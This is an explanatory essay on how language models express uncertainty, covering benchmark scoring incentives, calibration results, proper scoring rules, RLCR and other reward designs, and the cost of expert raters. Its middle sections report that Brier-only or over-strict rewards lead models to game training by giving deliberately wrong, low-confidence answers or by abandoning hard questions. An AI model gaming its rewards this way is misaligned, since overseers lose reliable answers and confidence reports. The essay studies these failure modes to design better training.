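In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a fair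 answer containing made-up facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should decline to answer, because answering would earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point. A model that is 95% sure should answer, for an average of 0.5 points.

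They show by argument what such tests reward, but didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect. Their argument also explains guessing better than it explains the absence of hedges. A grader who looks only for the right option can accept "I think it's B" as readily as "It's B", so the model can guess and hedge at the same time. If the grader is an AI judge that marks hedged answers down, the test discourages both abstaining and hedging.

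None of these explanations rules out an effect of human raters, and several causes could operate in the same model. However, these other causes limit what a developer can expect from hiring experts. Experts could reward better-placed hedges in their ratings, but this wouldn't change how a benchmark is scored or necessarily remove a model's bias towards its own answers.

### Where models stood in 2026

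*Wrong with Confidence* provides the clearest recent evidence on unprompted hedging. In May 2026, it tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without a key detail. For instance, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer these questions, they mentioned the missing context or said what they were assuming only 6% of the time. Across both forms of question, the models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

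Based on these figures, the models hedged about 17% of their answers overall. Needless hedging was uncommon, since they hedged only 8% of correct answers to complete questions, and some of those hedges may have reflected reasonable doubt. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also ran the models at the lowest reasoning settings, so the same models might do better in normal use.

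Stated confidence varies much more between models. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had to state a probability for each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

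Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so not every current model is overconfident.

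The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which makes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's tie with the volunteer less impressive. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer was right on 70.5% and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Varying their confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by about half and Gemini's by 28%. By this measure, the volunteer had a better sense of which answers to doubt, though one person is a small sample.

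*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports another test, which found strong overconfidence in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. In the version with buried evidence, these answers averaged 98% confidence and 81% accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. No model declined to answer, but the test didn't score abstention, so it gave them no incentive to abstain.

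*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verdicts more consistent with their stated confidence than their predecessors did when judging whether statements were faithful to a source. This is a narrow task, and a confidence percentage can be consistent with a verdict without being accurate.

Even a model with good probabilities has to turn them into suitable words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to pick one phrase for how likely each event was and another for how certain the prediction was. The models usually picked the same phrase for the same numbers, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models the key statistics directly didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, though the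 set included GPT-5.4.

### What developers' rules ask for

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, came out in May 2024 and ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one, as it must if the ranking is to encourage calibrated hedging.

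How doubtful an answer must be before the model should hedge depends on the points each outcome earns, not only on their ranking. Suppose the five outcomes earn 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A model does best by answering plainly when it is more than 50% sure and declining to answer when it is less sure, so hedging never has the highest expected score. If a confident wrong answer scores −2 instead of 0, the ranking is the same, but hedging is best when the model is between 50% and 75% sure. The people or graders who score answers during training therefore decide, in effect, how bad a confident error is, and specialists may judge that better in fields such as medicine.

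Developers publish little about whether their models hedge as intended. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results from dozens of ability and safety tests but none for calibration, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Without calibration results for successive models, outsiders can't tell whether a change in a developer's raters or instructions has improved its models' calibration.

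## Can scoring confidence against the right answer replace expert raters?

Neither lay nor expert raters can tell from a single answer how often a model gets similar questions wrong, so they can only guess how much doubt it should express. When questions have known answers, a program can instead check the model's answers and score its stated confidence against the results, over thousands of questions. Training on these scores has greatly improved the confidence percentages that models state, but it is harder to apply to the wording of hedges and to questions that nobody can mark right or wrong.

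### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. The Brier score, the squared-gap measure from *ConfidenceBench*, is proper.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of a group of questions and states the same confidence, q, for all of them. Its penalty is (1 − q)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong, so the average penalty is

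$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The squared term on the right is zero only when q is 0.7, so a stated confidence of 70% gives the lowest average penalty, 0.21. The average penalty is 0.25 at 50% and 0.30 at 100%.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest when q is 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. PPO-C, the earlier correction to the reward model's scores, has a similar flaw.

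Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers usually train them with a simpler reward of one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, which does not encourage the model to express doubt.

### Adding a calibration reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the reward for correctness with the Brier score. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), works as follows:

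1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. A program compares the answer with the reference answer and sets a to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. The program calculates the reward, R = a − (q − a)².
5. The training algorithm makes outputs more likely if they earned more than the model's other attempts at the same question.

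A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

One might worry that the model would learn to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, since these have a perfect Brier score. But they earn nothing under RLCR. An answer with a chance p of being right, stated with honest confidence, earns an average of

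$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This is never negative and rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove that this also works with other proper scoring rules if their penalties are suitably limited. The logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, can make giving wrong answers the better strategy.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares three versions of the model on these questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. Calibration error is in percentage points.

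| Version | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The accuracy and calibration error of the version trained only for correctness add up to about 100, which means it stated close to 100% confidence in everything, so its confidence didn't help identify wrong answers. However, the researchers had never trained this version to state its confidence and asked for it only in the test.

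In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, co-author Isha Puri says of ordinary training that "the models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time." The results support this on tasks the model wasn't trained on, where calibration error rose by six points. On the task it was trained on, calibration error fell because the model's accuracy rose toward its excessive confidence.

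The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the version rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on the trained task from 37 points to 34, while the RLCR version had an error of 9 points without analysis. But RLCR's error of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers.

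### How much should a confident error cost?

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a range of reward functions and found that the reward must include correctness. With the Brier score alone, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell almost to zero on every dataset, because the model could maximize its reward by giving wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them.

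Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR caused a subtler form of the same problem. The average reward for an honest answer becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On a question set similar to the one Damani and colleagues used, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when trained for correctness alone. On a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy dropped to almost zero.

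Developers can still choose among the reward functions that avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues prove that each is equivalent to a weighted combination of the threshold tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. In a test with threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. RLCR puts the most weight on low thresholds. Another function, the Brier-log hybrid, weights all thresholds equally, so a wrong answer with 99% confidence loses 3.6 points instead of RLCR's 0.98.

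Both functions reward a model most for reporting its true confidence, so the choice between them shouldn't affect a perfectly trained model. In practice, functions that were more lenient on overconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models, and rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. Strict functions could also lower accuracy. On the difficult maths problems, the hybrid reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easiest group from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives no reason to answer wrongly.

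Specialists could help choose these weights. A pharmacist might say that a model should state a drug dose plainly only if it is at least 99% sure, while a quiz writer might accept 60%. Choosing weights would take far less expert time than rating thousands of answers.

### Models that rarely say "30%"

A model can learn from a reward only if it sometimes does what the reward favours. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems. The models also stated high confidence in most of their wrong answers. In their analysis, the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it, so a model that almost never states "30%" learns very little about when to state it.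 The earlier formula for RLHF likewise implies that a model can't learn to hedge if it never hedges at the start.

After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To address this, they add a stage of supervised training first. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and either 100% if the answer is right or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. These targets still average 60%, the actual success rate.

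The researchers then balance the examples so that low targets appear as often as high ones. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the right answers. With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on maths and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly. The preparation also improved average calibration for the four other training methods they tried. An answer key was enough to produce the targets, so no rater had to decide how sure the model should sound.

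### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to pay the model for declining to answer. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average by answering. Declining pays better when

$$r > 2p - 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{1+r}{2}$$

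They tested several values of r on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each question had four options, plus "I don't know". The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

| Reward for "I don't know" | Declining pays below | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
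| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The first row fits the formula well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 declining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model declined. At r = 0.3, Qwen declined 41% of the questions and was right on 82% of those it answered.

Granite declined more questions than the formula justifies. At r = 0, it was right on 71% of the questions it answered, so at r = 0.3 it should still have answered some, but it declined them all. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.

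On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, and the reward alone didn't change that. Training it on examples that used the phrase at random helped, but also made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Even when this reward works, it teaches the model when to decline to answer, whereas a reader may prefer a doubtful answer with a warning.

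### From percentages to wording

A well-calibrated percentage doesn't guarantee well-calibrated wording, because the reward in RLCR applies only to the number. The model could state 60% confidence and still write its answer in the same assured tone as before. One solution is to rewrite the answer afterwards, using hedges that match the number.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, do this in two stages. The first teaches the model to state a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B stated 98% confidence that Joseph Urban was born in Zara. When the researchers repeated the question, it named Vienna, the correct answer, as well as Budapest, Ljubljana and several other places. By their measure, its confidence should have been 15%.

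During training, the model also predicts how many of its confidence statements match this measure. If an output does better than average, the "metacognitive" feedback gives that success up to twice the weight when the prediction is accurate. In the second stage, another language model adds hedges that people associate with the stated level of confidence and adapts them to the intended audience.

On a scale where 1 means a perfect match between expressed confidence and consistency, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and Llama from 0.60 to 0.84. Without the metacognitive feedback, the scores were 0.51 and 0.77. Rewriting the confidence numbers as words hardly changed the results, with both models scoring at least 0.82. However, the scale doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would score well by stating it with full confidence.

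Human evaluators preferred the rewritten answers to those of an earlier method in 95% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the quality they were judging. Two of the three settings involved an undergraduate preparing for an exam and a PhD student checking facts. In the third, the instructions called for the "careful, measured epistemic standards expected of a trained professional". The evaluators judged whether the hedges were varied, natural, helpful and suited to the setting, and were told to ignore whether the answers were correct. Their preferences are therefore weak evidence of whether professionals would find the hedges justified.

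Expressing confidence in words loses some precision. When Wang and colleagues had the model choose between "low", "medium" and "high", its calibration error on maths was 15.9 points, compared with 8.6 when it gave a percentage. Readers also disagree about what a hedge means, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a range of perceived confidence instead of a single number, but the ranges come from language models.

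Well-placed hedges can also make the unhedged errors more convincing. The user study *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) first hedged exactly the turns on which the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of these errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the system instead hedged according to its own uncertainty, acceptance of the errors it failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%. If this small rise is real, people may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the AI was right.

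### Training against a listener

Another way to train wording is to measure its effect on a listener. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model acted as a listener who didn't know the answers and decided whether to accept each one. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge by details and tone. They then ranked the outcomes:

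1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Direct preference optimisation then trained the speaker to favour the higher-ranked responses. After this training, Mistral-7B sounded much surer when it was right than when it was wrong. The simulated listener's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.54 before training and 0.58 for a version trained only to prefer right answers.

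Five crowdworkers then judged answers from the model before and after the training. On questions whose answers they didn't already know, they accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before the training and 17 of 41 after it. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The trained model was also sometimes rude. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering "December" with 100% confidence.

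This result matters for the choice of raters because the listener stood in for a lay person. In ordinary RLHF, a lay rater who is convinced by a confident error rewards it. Here, the same reaction lowers the model's score because the answer is checked against an answer key. Developers may therefore be able to use lay reactions to teach calibrated hedging if they have the right answers.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole paragraphs. The model writes a paragraph about a topic, and a simulated reader uses it to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer, so a probability of 60% scores −0.5 and 10% scores −2.3. The model can write "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" and still earn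 a fair score for narrowing the choice.

Human readers made better-calibrated predictions from this model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their predictions were at least as accurate. In tests with a simulated reader, the improvement in calibration carried over from the trivia questions used in training to biomedical questions.

### Questions without an answer key

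All these methods except the consistency reward need someone to have already determined the right answer. In medicine, that person was often a specialist. Jha and colleagues' questions came from medical entrance exams, and Band and colleagues' biomedical test used questions annotated by experts. Scoring against the answer key reuses this expertise, so a specialist doesn't have to judge each new answer.

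Many of the questions people bring to a chatbot have no answer key. Whether to accept a settlement or have a risky operation depends on a person's circumstances and priorities as well as on facts. Good advice can also turn out badly, so the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was right. Band and colleagues would ideally reward a model according to users' real decisions, but they say such rewards are hard to obtain. Even factual answers can be partly right, and Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

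Training on checkable questions might improve how a model handles questions that can't be checked. RLCR improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but those tasks all had answer keys too. To find out whether the improvement extends to legal advice or disputed treatments, someone would have to judge whether the model's doubts were reasonable.

Experts could separate the parts of an answer that need different kinds of scoring. A lawyer could check the claims about what a statute says, identify points on which courts disagree, and judge whether the advice states its assumptions clearly. The claims about the statute could then be scored against a reference answer, while the handling of disagreements and assumptions would need criteria like those physicians write for uncertainty.

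A panel could also supply a probability where there is no agreed answer. If 7 of 10 specialists endorse a claim and the model's confidence is scored against the verdict of one chosen at random, the best answer is 70%, by the same Brier derivation. This would teach the model to express how divided experts are, which is useful when the evidence is contested. It wouldn't protect the model from a mistake that the whole panel shares.

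Expert judgement is too expensive to use on every training answer. Xu and colleagues' specialists took about 20 minutes per answer. At $100 an hour, well below the highest pay Bloomberg reported, each judgement would cost about $33. Jha and colleagues trained on about 8,000 questions and generated eight answers to each, or about 64,000 answers in a single pass. Having an expert judge each answer once would cost about $2.1 million.

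A developer would therefore probably have experts judge a sample of answers, then train a reward model or instruct an AI judge to score the rest. That would bring back the risk that the automated scorer penalises hedges the experts would have accepted. To check for this, the developer could have experts choose between hedged and plain versions of some answers and test whether the scorer's choices match theirs.
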